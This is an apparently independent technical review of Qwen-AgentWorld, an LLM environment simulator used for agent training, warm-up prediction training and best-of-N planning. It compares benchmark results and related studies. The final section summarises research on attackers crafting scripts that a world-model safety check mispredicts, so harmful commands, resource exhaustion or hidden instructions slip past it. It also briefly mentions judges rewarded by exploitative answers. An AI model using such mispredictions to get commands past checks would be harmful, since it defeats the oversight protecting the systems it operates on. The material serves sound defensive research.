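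Mao and colleagues instead kept the simulated pages and used the real program to check the final scores in a quarter of the groups of attempts. They chose the groups where a correction would probably change the advantages most, which aren't always the groups with the most errors. For example, if the simulator approves eight attempts that all failed, correcting the scores leaves them equal, so the agent learns nothing from the group either way. With this method, the agent solved 61.0% of 200 test tasks, compared with 53.5% when the researchers picked the groups at random.

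### 4,000 simulated OpenClaw environments

Qwen's experiments rely mainly on a good simulator and detailed prompts. The broadest experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that handle everyday digital tasks such as scheduling, sorting email, managing files and browsing. OpenClaw doesn't appear in Qwen-AgentWorld's training data.

Qwen began with a small pool of real OpenClaw sessions and reduced each one to a starting situation and a request. It generated 4,000 environments from these by varying details such as the contents of the workspace while keeping the basic workflow, and by rewording the requests, changing their difficulty or combining several into one. It also generated a rubric for each task describing what should be true at the end. The agent was the released Qwen3.5-35B model.

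| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Sim RL with Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulator | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Sim RL with Qwen-AgentWorld-397B as the simulator | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The quality of the simulation seems to matter, because a general-purpose model barely helped when used as the simulator (middle row). If the generated tasks and rubrics were enough to improve the agent, that model should have worked too.

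The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from world-model training, because Qwen built its simulator from a different model than Qwen3.6-Plus. The released Qwen3.5-397B would have been a better control, especially since it already simulated environments more accurately than Qwen3.6-Plus on AgentWorldBench. Qwen also didn't train an agent on the real OpenClaw, so the experiment shows that training in a simulator can help an agent with unfamiliar software, but not how it compares with training on the real software.

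Qwen says the simulator works here without domain-specific adaptation, which is true of its weights, but the environments were based on real OpenClaw sessions. A developer with no recordings of a new system would have to create the starting situations some other way.

### Tool servers with written instructions

Controlled simulation adds instructions that change how the environment behaves. To test it on tool servers, Qwen took sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had solved tasks on real servers, kept those that passed an automatic check, and turned each into a prompt with three parts:

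- The initial state describes the available tools and how the servers are configured.
- The environment summary describes what the agent can't see, such as the contents of databases, the permission settings and which services are running.
- The control instructions specify how the simulator should respond at each turn, including errors to inject and results to withhold, and what the final state must be for the task to count as solved.

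Suppose the task is to email everyone who has overdue equipment. The summary might list 60 loans, seven of them overdue. Under its instructions, the simulator might return only 20 loans at a time and make the email service fail once. To succeed, the agent would have to send one message to each of the seven borrowers. An agent that reads only the first 20 loans, or gives up after the error, would fail, though it might often succeed on a real server.

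The agent was Qwen's internal 35B SFT checkpoint. Qwen tested it on Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, and on MCPMark, which has 127 tasks. Both benchmarks run on real software and use programs to check the outcomes.

| Agent | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark | MCPMark tasks solved (from category scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Sim RL | 32.4 | 21.5 | 29 |
| Sim RL without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 | 33 |
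| Sim RL with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 | 43 |

Qwen's reported MCPMark gain of 12.3 points would be 15 or 16 tasks out of 127. The published scores for MCPMark's six categories imply a slightly smaller gain of 14 tasks, or 11 points. The scores fit categories of 30, 23, 21, 28 and 21 tasks, which leaves four for the sixth, and they add up to the totals in the last column. By this count, the agent solved five more tasks in Notion, four more involving files, four more involving Postgres databases and one more involving a website. It did not improve on GitHub.

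Qwen concludes that Sim RL cannot work in this domain without control. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one controlled and one uncontrolled training run. Uncontrolled training also raised the MCPMark score a little, and the ten-task difference between the two runs has a standard error of roughly seven tasks, or somewhat less because both agents faced the same tasks.

It is also unclear which part of the control helped. Qwen attributes the weak result without instructions to the simulator lacking the grounding to respond faithfully, which suggests that describing the hidden state and the required outcome helped. But Qwen also credits the injected errors and withheld results with exposing the agent's weaknesses. A developer should spend time documenting the real system if the description matters more, or thinking up failures if the added difficulties do. Training one agent with the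 full description but no injected errors or withheld results would help show which matters more.

Another limit of the method is that the prompts come from sessions in which strong agents solved the task, and the instructions specify responses turn by turn. A weaker agent will often take a different route, perhaps by calling a tool the strong agent never used. The prompts then give the simulator less guidance, and hallucination drift becomes more likely.

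### Searching invented worlds

Search is the domain that Qwen-AgentWorld simulates least accurately. For search, Qwen trained the agents in fictional worlds, where no real web page can contradict the simulator's output.

Qwen built 1,000 of these worlds, each around a database with 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. The choice of what each database contains is based on real documents about its subject, and a language model fills the tables. Software then runs a query on the database to get an answer, and a question in ordinary language is written to match the query. This guarantees that every question has a known answer.

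One of Qwen's examples is a ranking of the 2029 smartphone market, with real brands and invented models. An agent in this world might have to find every phone in the top 20 that costs less than $500, along with its maker and battery size. Qwen checked that the facts followed realistic patterns, such as plausible price ranges, and couldn't be found with a real search.

One reason for inventing the facts is that, as in the Mars example, the agent can't answer from memory and has to search.

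Qwen's further reason is that the agent can't confuse invented facts with real ones. A simulated version of the real web might contain plausible errors that the agent later repeats as true. Real and invented facts are less clearly separated in worlds that mix real brands with invented products, although training rewards the agent for finding answers in the simulated results, not for memorising them.

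The simulator also had instructions to make searching harder. Its result snippets, the short extracts under each link, had to "tease information without fully answering". Each results page mixed useful links with less relevant ones. To get complete answers, the agent had to open pages with a separate extraction tool and combine what it found.

Qwen tested the agents on WideSearch, 200 tasks that ask for a table of facts from the real web. The main score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's entries that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct entries that it found:

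$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct table has 50 cells and the agent fills in 40, of which 30 are right, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 66.7%. Qwen reports F1 for single cells (items) and for whole rows. Row scores are lower because one wrong cell can make the whole row count as wrong.

| Agent | Item F1 before | Item F1 after | Row F1 before | Row F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B SFT checkpoint | 34.02 | 50.31 | 13.72 | 24.21 |
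| 397B SFT checkpoint | 70.11 | 73.98 | 45.69 | 51.74 |

These are good results for agents that never used a real search engine during this training. They show that habits such as rewording a query and comparing sources carry over from invented pages to real ones. The larger agent gained much less, probably because it already had most of these habits.

### Does simulated search beat live search?

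Qwen claims that simulation trains agents better than real environments alone. The claim rests on one comparison, in which Qwen trained the same 35B checkpoint using a live search engine. The figures are from the first 60 training steps, and the call counts are averages per task.

| | Before training | Simulated search | Live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item F1 on WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 | 45.6 |
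| Searches | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Page extractions | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Both agents learned to search less often, but only the agent trained in simulation learned to open more pages. Qwen convincingly attributes this difference to the search snippets. Real snippets often contain enough information, so the agent trained on live search stopped opening pages. The agent trained in simulation had to open pages because its snippets never contained enough. Opening pages helps on WideSearch because it asks for complete tables.

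This explanation also weakens the claim, because the useful lesson came from the short snippets, which a developer can produce without a simulator. A few lines of code between the agent and a real search engine could cut every snippet to ten words. Qwen didn't try this. If an agent trained that way also reached about 50, the advantage would come from the short snippets rather than the simulation.

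The tasks differed as well. The simulated tasks came from databases similar to the tables required in WideSearch, and the agent couldn't answer them from memory. Qwen doesn't describe the tasks for live search. An agent can't look up invented phones on the real web, but Qwen could have made the comparison fairer by simulating search results for the real questions, or by writing the invented pages in advance and putting them into an ordinary search index.

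The 4.7-point gap is probably too large to be caused by variation between tests, since Qwen measured the untrained checkpoint in two separate experiments and got 34.02 and 33.38. But results can vary more between two training runs with identical settings than between two tests of the same model, and Qwen reports only one run of each kind. Another drawback is that the agent trained in simulation makes about 7.5 calls per task, compared with 5 for the agent trained on live search.

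Mao and colleagues ran a closer comparison in WebShop, using the same algorithm to train one copy of an agent on the real program and another on a simulator. After 150 updates, the agent trained on the real program solved 63.5% of the 200 test tasks and the one trained in simulation solved 56.5%, a difference of 14 tasks. Three agents that began with 30 updates on the real program and then practised on a mixture of the two did best, solving 64.5%, 67.0% and 68.5%.

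These numbers are noisy too. The agent that ended at 68.5% had scored 52.5% only 30 updates earlier. The simulator was also a small model with known weaknesses in product search, so a better one might narrow the gap. Still, DreamGym also found that training in simulation alone was usually a little worse than real training, and that combining the two was usually better. Simia's office tasks are an exception, with the simulator giving the agent more helpful feedback than the real software did.

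Qwen's claim is therefore too broad. Its experiment shows that well-designed simulated training can beat ordinary live training on a test suited to the simulated training, but not that simulation itself is the better way to train. Qwen never trained an agent in both kinds of environment, which the other studies suggest is the most promising option.

### What real tests do and don't rule out

An agent might improve in simulation by learning the simulator's quirks or by picking up hints that leak from its instructions. Qwen says that it tested the agents on real software, with tasks not used in training, and that doing so "eliminates this concern".

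The reply answers the most serious version of the worry, that the agent learned nothing but tricks. Such an agent wouldn't solve more MCPMark tasks, because programs check the results on real servers. But a test score shows only the net effect of training. An agent can pick up good and bad habits together, and its score will rise as long as the good ones matter more in that test. The habit of opening pages, for example, came directly from the simulator's design. It helped on WideSearch, but it would waste time and money on a simple question whose answer is in the first snippet.

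To find such habits, developers can compare the agent's performance inside and outside the simulation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a definition from robotics:

$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi)$$

Here $\psi_s(\pi)$ is the agent's score in simulation and $\psi_r(\pi)$ is its score on the same measure in reality. An agent that solves 90% of its tasks in simulation and 60% in reality has a gap of 30 percentage points. Qwen publishes only real scores, so nobody outside the team can calculate the gap for its agents.

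Liu and colleagues divide the causes of the gap into four kinds. The examples in the table apply their scheme to language-model simulators.

| Gap | What differs between simulation and reality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent reads | Real users make typing errors or write in another language, while the simulated requests are tidy |
| Action | What the agent can do, and how reliably | The simulator accepts a command that the real system rejects |
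| Transition | What happens after an action | A real service times out or returns half a result, while the simulated one always works |
| Reward | What counts as success | The simulation ignores the cost of extra calls, or counts a failed task as solved |

Controlled simulation mainly addresses the transition gap. Robotics engineers often train a robot under deliberately varied conditions, such as different amounts of friction, so that it is more likely to handle unexpected conditions in the real world. This is called domain randomisation, and Qwen's injected errors apply the same idea to software.

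There is evidence that agents need this kind of practice. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on tool-use tasks disturbed in 22 ways. Typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%. When the first tool call returned an error such as a timeout, accuracy fell by roughly 30%, and misleading information about the tools lowered it by roughly 40%. Training a 3-billion-parameter agent on disturbed requests and tool descriptions closed about 27% of the gap for failed calls, even though the training included no failed calls. The researchers had left them out because a fixed set of training examples can't react when the agent tries again. Qwen's approach has a real advantage here because a simulator can respond to each new attempt.

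Varying the simulated environments doesn't help with a mistake that the simulator makes in all of them, such as accepting an invalid command. The error can be found only by using the real system, so agents still need some real interaction even if most of their training is simulated. Qwen plans a router that would choose between the simulator and the real environment for each query.

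## Does learning to predict the environment make a better agent?

The experiments with simulators kept the agent and the world model separate. Qwen also trained a model to predict observations, a stage it calls a warm-up, and then used the same model as an agent in real environments. After the warm-up, the model did better on all seven agent benchmarks in the paper, although it had not called any tools during that training.

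### The warm-up experiment

Qwen began with its internal 35B SFT checkpoint. Each training problem contained part of a recorded session and the next action, and the model predicted the observation that would follow. The reward was the same mix of judge scores and program checks that Qwen used for its simulator. Every problem ended after one answer, so the model never issued a command or completed a task during this training. Qwen then gave it tools and tested it as an agent without further training.

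| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 33.25 | 39.55 | +6.30 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real code repositories | 64.47 | 67.86 | +3.39 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software engineering | 42.18 | 47.42 | +5.24 |
| WideSearch, items | Collecting facts from the web | 33.38 | 46.17 | +12.79 |
| WideSearch, rows | The same, scored by whole rows | 13.27 | 20.14 | +6.87 |
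| Claw-Eval | Everyday digital tasks | 53.60 | 64.88 | +11.28 |
| QwenClawBench | Everyday digital tasks | 39.76 | 49.43 | +9.67 |
| BFCL v4 | Choosing and calling functions | 62.29 | 71.25 | +8.96 |

Some of these gains are small in absolute terms. Qwen ran each of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks five times, and successes rose from about 148 to about 176 out of 445 attempts, an increase of roughly two standard errors. Chance is still unlikely to explain seven benchmarks rising together, although all the results come from a single training run.

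Qwen counts the two Claw benchmarks and BFCL v4 as out of domain because its world-model training contained no OpenClaw or function-calling data. For BFCL, this is only partly convincing. The benchmark's overall score fits a weighted average in which web search and memory count for 20% each, multi-turn conversations for 30%, and three other categories for 10% each. With these weights, web search and multi-turn conversations account for 7.0 of the 9.0 points gained. The three categories weighted at 10% rose by 1.9 to 2.4 points each. Search was one of the domains in Qwen's prediction data, and the tool-server sessions in that data consist of JSON calls much like BFCL's. The transfer is still notable, because the model had only received such calls as input and had never been trained to generate them.

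### Catching up with a finished model

The SFT checkpoint is an unfinished model, and Qwen's paper also includes the finished model's scores on the two Claw benchmarks. All scores below are averages of three runs with the same context limit.

| Model | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| SFT checkpoint after the warm-up | 64.9 | 49.4 |
| Released Qwen3.5-35B | 65.4 | 47.9 |

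The warm-up brought the checkpoint to about the level of the released model, which Qwen had produced through its ordinary development. The checkpoint scored half a point lower on one benchmark and 1.5 points higher on the other. A developer who downloads the released model therefore can't expect a warm-up to add another ten points. Qwen doesn't report the released model's scores on the other five benchmarks, so its paper doesn't show whether the same is true there.

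This result could still be useful because the warm-up needs only recordings and a judge, whereas ordinary agent training needs working environments and a way to check each task. If prediction can replace part of that training, it would save a lot of engineering work.

It is also possible that almost any reinforcement learning would have improved this checkpoint, and the WideSearch results give some reason to suspect so. The same checkpoint reached an item score of 45.6 after training on a live search engine, 50.3 after training in simulated search, and 46.2 after the warm-up, which involved no searching. These three different kinds of training produced gains of 12 to 16 points. They may have taught different skills of similar value, or they may all have taught something general, such as reasoning carefully over a long context before answering.

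A control experiment would help separate these explanations. Qwen could have trained a second copy of the checkpoint for the same number of steps on an unrelated task, such as mathematics or questions about long documents, and tested it on the same seven benchmarks. It could also have applied the warm-up to the released model. The paper includes neither experiment.

### The mail server and the 78.3%

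Qwen's explanation is that the warm-up teaches the agent to predict what an action will do and to change its plan if the predicted result is bad. Its main example is a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent has to configure the mail server Postfix and the mailing-list manager Mailman so that a message to `reading-group-join@local.edu` reaches Mailman.

Both versions of the model set the delivery route with `transport_maps`, but Postfix still rejected the message with an error about an unknown local recipient. The version from before the warm-up reasoned that Postfix chooses the route first and checks the recipient afterwards, in which case the routing option should have been enough. It kept changing related settings until it ran out of time.

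After the warm-up, the model instead predicted, correctly, that Postfix checks the recipient against its list of known recipients before it looks up the route. No change to the routing could therefore help. The model added Mailman's addresses to that list, through `local_recipient_maps`, and passed every test.

The case shows how a prediction can change an agent's plan, but the Qwen team selected it and doesn't report how often each version solved this task over the five runs. The model probably already knew the facts about Postfix from documentation in its original training data. The error message also mentions local recipients, so an agent that read errors more carefully might have found the same fix.

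For broader evidence, Qwen measured the model's prediction accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the turns in which its reasoning contained an explicit prediction. A prediction counted as correct if the real output agreed with it in meaning. Accuracy rose from 69.9% before the warm-up to 78.3% after. Qwen calls this "direct evidence" that the agent improved because it predicts better before acting.

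The figures don't support a conclusion that strong. They leave out every turn without a stated prediction, and Qwen doesn't report how many turns remain or whether the model predicts more often than before. The two versions also made their predictions in different sessions, so one may have had easier outcomes to predict. For example, a model that is right about 90% of easy outcomes and 50% of hard ones has an accuracy of 70% if half of its predictions are easy. If 70% are easy, its accuracy rises to 78% without any improvement on either kind. A more capable agent could easily produce such a shift, because it gets into fewer confusing situations.

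The remedy is to test both versions on the same turns. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) did this for terminal agents, using 2,168 sessions recorded by a different, stronger model. It compared agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with agents trained with an added prediction loss. Ordinary training hardly changed how well an agent predicted the terminal's output, even though the agent solved many more tasks. With the added loss, a 14-billion-parameter agent's average prediction loss per token fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, which corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of the correct token from 79% to 93%. On less familiar tasks the rise was smaller, for example from 68% to 73%.

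These results show that prediction training can improve a model's predictions on another agent's actions. According to the theorem by Richens and colleagues, a general agent must have a world model, but the results suggest that this world model doesn't automatically improve with every gain in task success. The results don't show that the better predictions caused the better actions.

### An experiment with a control

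The closest independent test of Qwen's idea includes the kind of control that Qwen's experiment lacks. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu and colleagues used RL to train small models to predict observations, with the all-or-nothing reward for similar meaning described earlier. The model had 7 billion parameters for ALFWorld and 8 billion for τ²-Bench, the customer-service environment. Both models learned from recordings of their own attempts.

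The control received the same data and amount of training, but was rewarded only for using the right format. The table shows average success rates over three test runs for the main conditions.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Prediction, by fine-tuning | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Prediction, by RL | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Agent RL on tasks | 81.0% | 38.0% |
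| Prediction by fine-tuning, then agent RL | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Prediction by RL, then agent RL | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The control also got tidier output and exposure to the environment but hardly improved, so these explain little of the gain. This comparison is the best evidence that learning to predict can help an agent. On τ²-Bench, learning to predict helped as much as training on the tasks themselves.

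But fine-tuning on the same prediction data, instead of using RL, severely hurt the agent's performance on ALFWorld. It also damaged unrelated abilities. The model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 67.2, compared with 74.9 after RL on the prediction task. Qwen's warm-up also uses RL, but its paper reports no test of whether the model lost other abilities.

The choice of reward also matters, and the study's results on this are less encouraging for Qwen. When Yu and colleagues replaced their reward with graded scores from a language-model judge, success on ALFWorld dropped to 3.6%. With a judge that gave only 0 or 1, it was 14.5%. On τ²-Bench, the two versions reached 33.7% and 31.3% respectively, close to the score with no training. The judge sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its weaknesses. Qwen also relies mostly on a judge, but uses five criteria,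 some program checks and a stronger starting model. The contrast suggests that these details matter and that a developer who copies only the general idea could make an agent worse.

The strength of the starting model also mattered. On τ²-Bench, a 7-billion-parameter model from an older series struggled to use its knowledge of the environment to make better decisions, while newer models with 8 and 30 billion parameters improved substantially. This may be why the warm-up worked well on Qwen's 35B checkpoint.

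Yu and colleagues also found that after prediction training, the share of tool calls on τ²-Bench with invented names or wrong arguments fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. On ALFWorld, invalid or unproductive actions fell from 59.3% to 39.5%. These results suggest a simpler mechanism than the one Qwen proposes. An agent that has practised predicting error messages may learn which commands the environment accepts, which would improve its actions even if it doesn't look ahead when choosing them. Qwen could check for this by counting invalid calls before and after its warm-up.

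### What remains after training on tasks

The paper claims that world-model training "increases the upper bound" of agent performance, but Qwen's experiment stops after this warm-up, before any agent RL. To test the claim, Qwen would need to give the same agent RL to two copies of the checkpoint, one with the warm-up and one without, and compare their final performance. If both reached the same level, the warm-up would only have saved time.

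Studies of smaller models have made this comparison. In the table above, warming up agents by training them with RL to predict the environment added 6.9 points to their final score on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ²-Bench. However, the warm-up was an extra stage of training, so part of the gain could come from more training overall.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, kept the number of training steps equal. Their method starts from an expert's recorded session. At each point, the model proposes actions that the expert didn't take, and the researchers carry them out to see what happens. For example, entering an invalid date on a flight-booking site produces an error message that never appears in a flawless recording. The model first learns to predict these results, then to imitate the expert.

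Across eight benchmarks and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, agents that had learned to predict their environment beat those trained by imitation alone in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. The gains ranged from 0.9 points on a search benchmark to 18.4 on WebShop. The researchers then trained the agents further by RL on WebShop, ALFWorld and a search benchmark. The agents that had learned prediction stayed ahead of those that had only imitated experts, though their lead grew on ALFWorld and shrank in some other cases.

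Yu and colleagues, however, found no clear gain when they repeated the prediction method with their own recordings and settings. Success rose from 82.5% to 83.1% on ALFWorld and fell from 43.7% to 43.3% on τ²-Bench, both within the variation between runs. Their imitation baseline on ALFWorld was already stronger than the original one, which left less room for improvement.

Prediction may not be the best use of the same experience. Zhang and colleagues also had the model write an explanation of why the expert's action had led to a better result than its own, then trained it on the explanation together with the expert's action. This method did better than prediction in 13 of the 24 comparisons, worse in nine and equally well in two. It was especially effective for travel planning, where the 8-billion-parameter model reached 32.2%, compared with 25.0% after learning prediction and 17.2% after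 imitation alone.

A developer can also train both abilities at once. In ECHO, the agent attempts real terminal tasks, and training reduces a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{env}}$$

The first term is ordinary agent RL, which adjusts only the agent's actions. The second is the average prediction loss on the terminal's output, weighted by $\lambda$. The model already processes that output when it computes the first term, so the second needs no extra attempts and almost no extra computation. The second term also lets the model learn from failed attempts. An 8-billion-parameter agent often succeeded in fewer than 15% of its attempts. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, the model learns nothing from them through GRPO, but it can still learn to predict the error messages and file listings.

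Shrivastava and colleagues compared agents trained for 500 steps with and without the second term. The first pair of columns shows results on 100 unseen tasks from the training collection. The last pair shows the number of successes in 445 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, calculated from the published percentages.

| Starting model | New tasks, RL alone | New tasks, with prediction | Terminal-Bench 2.0, RL alone | Terminal-Bench 2.0, with prediction |
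|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 12 (2.7%) | 23 (5.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B after imitating an expert | 63.5% | 73.1% | 34 (7.6%) | 35 (7.9%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 23 (5.2%) | 48 (10.8%) |

Qwen cites this study as independent validation because prediction roughly doubled performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It did so for two of the three models, which started from very low success rates. The model that had first imitated an expert gained only one success, although it improved clearly on the easier tasks. Qwen's checkpoint had also been fine-tuned and solved a third of the benchmark, so the doubling is weak evidence of how much it would gain. Qwen also cites DyMo (Guo and colleagues, 2025) as showing that next-state prediction improves agents on interactive tasks.

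Values of $\lambda$, the weight on prediction, between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well, and the reported runs used 0.05. At 0.1, the agents stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some began repeating behaviour whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. Qwen's warm-up can't fail this way because its actions come from fixed recordings. In an earlier co-training study, Lu, Lin and colleagues found that an ordinary prediction loss slightly harmed agents in ALFWorld and WebShop, so a setting that works for terminals may not suit other environments.

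Shrivastava and colleagues also switched off the reward for solving tasks and continued training for 100 steps on prediction alone. This resembles Qwen's warm-up, except that the agent predicted the results of its own actions. At the best stage of each run, success had risen by 3.8 points on tasks like those in training, 5.2 on a harder set and 10.0 on Python programming tasks, but had fallen by 3.9 on a fourth set. The researchers suspect that Python's error messages help the model find the next correction, whereas the output in the fourth set was less closely tied to the right action. For the unfamiliar tasks, they also had to discard attempts with malformed tool calls, because otherwise the model mostly learned to predict its own failures.

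### Looking ahead during a task

An agent can also consult a separate world model while it works. It tries an action in simulation, reads the predicted result, and decides whether to take the action in the actual environment. Qian and colleagues gave nine vision-language models this option in four kinds of task, including box-pushing puzzles and navigation through a house. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

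Two models did better on average with the simulator, by one and two percentage points. One stayed the same, and six did worse by four to eight points. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its score fell the most. GPT-5 used it in only 21% of tasks and gained one point overall, but its score rose from 77% to 89% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. When the researchers required the agents to simulate before acting, average results fell in all four kinds of task.

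Many agents got stuck in loops of simulating and replanning. Others asked the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. The step limit may also have hurt performance. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action counts towards the same limit as a real one, so an agent that looks ahead has fewer steps left for the task. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the tasks are visual, so newer agents working with text may do better. Still, perfect predictions evidently aren't enough if the agent doesn't know when to ask for them or how to use them.

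One solution is to take that decision away from the agent. In best-of-N planning, the agent makes N complete attempts at a task inside a simulator, a model selects the most promising one, and only that attempt's actions run on the real system. This is attractive for a company's live database, where trial runs could delete records and making a full copy may be impossible.

Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, used the public Qwen-AgentWorld-35B as a baseline for this kind of planning. They compared it with Simia's method, which some of them had helped to develop and which prompts a general model, and with their own new simulator. The new simulator can look things up in the real environment up to six times per prediction, without changing anything, and can run small Python programs to construct the output.

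The selected attempt counts as a success only if it works in the real environment. Each cell below gives the success rate in per cent for N = 1, 4 and 16. The general model in the second and last columns is Qwen3.5-35B.

| Tasks | Prompted simulator | Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | Simulator with read access |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 36.0 / 44.0 / 52.0 | 54.0 / 58.0 / 64.0 | 66.0 / 70.0 / 76.0 |
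| τ-bench, retail | 7.0 / 10.5 / 14.0 | 36.8 / 52.6 / 62.3 | 63.2 / 75.4 / 79.8 |
| AppWorld, level 1 | 17.1 / 23.3 / 31.8 | 17.8 / 40.3 / 53.5 | 40.3 / 53.5 / 64.3 |
| AppWorld, level 2 | 5.6 / 10.1 / 12.6 | 17.2 / 24.2 / 32.3 | 28.8 / 34.9 / 48.5 |
| AppWorld, level 3 | 1.6 / 5.4 / 6.2 | 7.4 / 9.3 / 13.2 | 13.6 / 19.0 / 33.3 |
| OfficeBench, one app | 11.8 / 17.2 / 24.7 | 60.2 / 66.7 / 67.7 | 61.3 / 69.9 / 72.0 |
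| OfficeBench, two apps | 8.4 / 17.9 / 21.1 | 43.2 / 60.0 / 65.3 | 62.1 / 68.4 / 74.7 |
| OfficeBench, three apps | 2.7 / 4.5 / 7.1 | 14.3 / 24.1 / 33.0 | 21.4 / 35.7 / 42.0 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that their simulator beat Qwen-AgentWorld in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 12.4 points. The same table shows a strong result for Qwen-AgentWorld, which beat the prompted general model of the same size in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 24.4 points. That result is also the independent closed-loop evidence that the earlier studies of drift lacked. At N = 1 there is nothing to select, so the score depends on whether actions planned in the simulated world also work in the real one.

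The researchers ran the other two methods with larger models as well. The averages below cover all eight groups of tasks.

| Model | Method | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Prompted | 11.3 | 16.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | Trained to predict | 31.4 | 41.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Read access | 44.6 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted | 12.6 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Read access | 52.2 | 61.1 | 66.0 |
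| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Prompted | 15.8 | 21.3 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Read access | 47.9 | 61.9 | 73.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen's 397B simulator had almost tied on AgentWorldBench, but here the much smaller 35B simulator scored more than twice as high as a prompted GPT-5.4. Single-step scores evidently understate how much specialised training helps over a whole session, at least compared with this style of prompting.

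Read access helps because it gives a simulator hidden state, such as a shop's order records, that it would otherwise have to invent. Li and colleagues also prove that choosing each lookup after seeing the result of the last one can be far more efficient than collecting all the context in advance. Suppose a customer record points to one of ten accounts, the account to one of ten policies, and the policy to one of ten exceptions. Following the chain takes at most four lookups. A system that has to choose all its lookups in advance must cover most of the 1,000 possible paths to be reliable.

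The comparison therefore doesn't show that a general model understands environments better than Qwen-AgentWorld does. The study doesn't test Qwen-AgentWorld with the same read access, which might combine both advantages. Its main results also compare simulators only with each other, not with an agent that works in the real system and reads each result as it arrives, the setup most developers would otherwise use.

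## Security and safety when a model plays the environment

In best-of-N planning, the agent runs whichever plan worked best in simulation, so if the simulator wrongly predicts that a harmful command is safe, the agent may run it on a real system. Simulation errors can also teach an agent bad habits during training, or let a dangerous agent pass a safety test. Qwen's paper reports no safety evaluation, so the evidence on these risks comes from other groups.

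### Attacks on an agent that checks its commands first

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) studies an agent that uses a world model to predict what a command would do before running it on a real machine. The attacker controls some of the agent's input, such as a script the agent downloads. The attacker doesn't need access to the world model, only a script whose effects the model will predict wrongly.

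Such a mistake can also happen without an attacker. In one of their examples, a clean-up script deletes old files from a folder whose location is stored in a system setting. The world model simulates the script as if the setting had its usual value, but on the real machine the setting is empty, so the script deletes system programs instead.

An attacker could exploit wrong predictions to get a harmful command past the check, or to keep the machine busy with a program that the world model predicts will finish quickly. A script with an enormous output could also increase the cost, because the simulator has to write the output and the agent has to read it. Even after the agent deletes a password from the disk, the password remains in the simulator's history, where an attacker may be able to recover it.

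The researchers identified seven causes of wrong predictions and tested each with 100 short scripts. To imitate an attacker with few resources, they had a free language model write the scripts. They ran each script in an isolated environment for up to 30 seconds, then asked Qwen-AgentWorld-35B and Meta's CWM to predict its output and exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

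| Cause | Qwen-AgentWorld, exit code | Qwen-AgentWorld, output | CWM, exit code | CWM, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long computations | 72 | 48 | 56 | 31 |
| Random or order-dependent results | 94 | 31 | 92 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar software versions | 95 | 41 | 85 | 9 |
| Outside devices and networks | 87 | 5 | 93 | 11 |
| Very long outputs | 87 | 25 | 26 | 16 |
| Code that looks like a familiar algorithm but isn't | 100 | 91 | 90 | 31 |
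| Instructions hidden in the script | 100 | 96 | 99 | 55 |
| All 700 scripts | 91 | 48 | 77 | 23 |

Imgrund and colleagues consider the first four causes fundamental and the other three fixable in principle. No simulator can determine whether a network connection is currently working without outside information.

The researchers write in their abstract that attackers can cause mispredictions with a success rate of up to 95%. For Qwen-AgentWorld, this figure comes from the category of outside devices and networks, where only 5% of outputs matched. The test counts any difference in the text, so a wrong clock time counts as much as a missed deletion. Even a second run on the same real machine would sometimes fail the test, because the time or the order of processes would have changed. The 95% therefore measures how often the simulator is inexact, not how often an attack succeeds. The researchers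 deliberately published no complete attack, and they know of no publicly available agent that relies on a world model.

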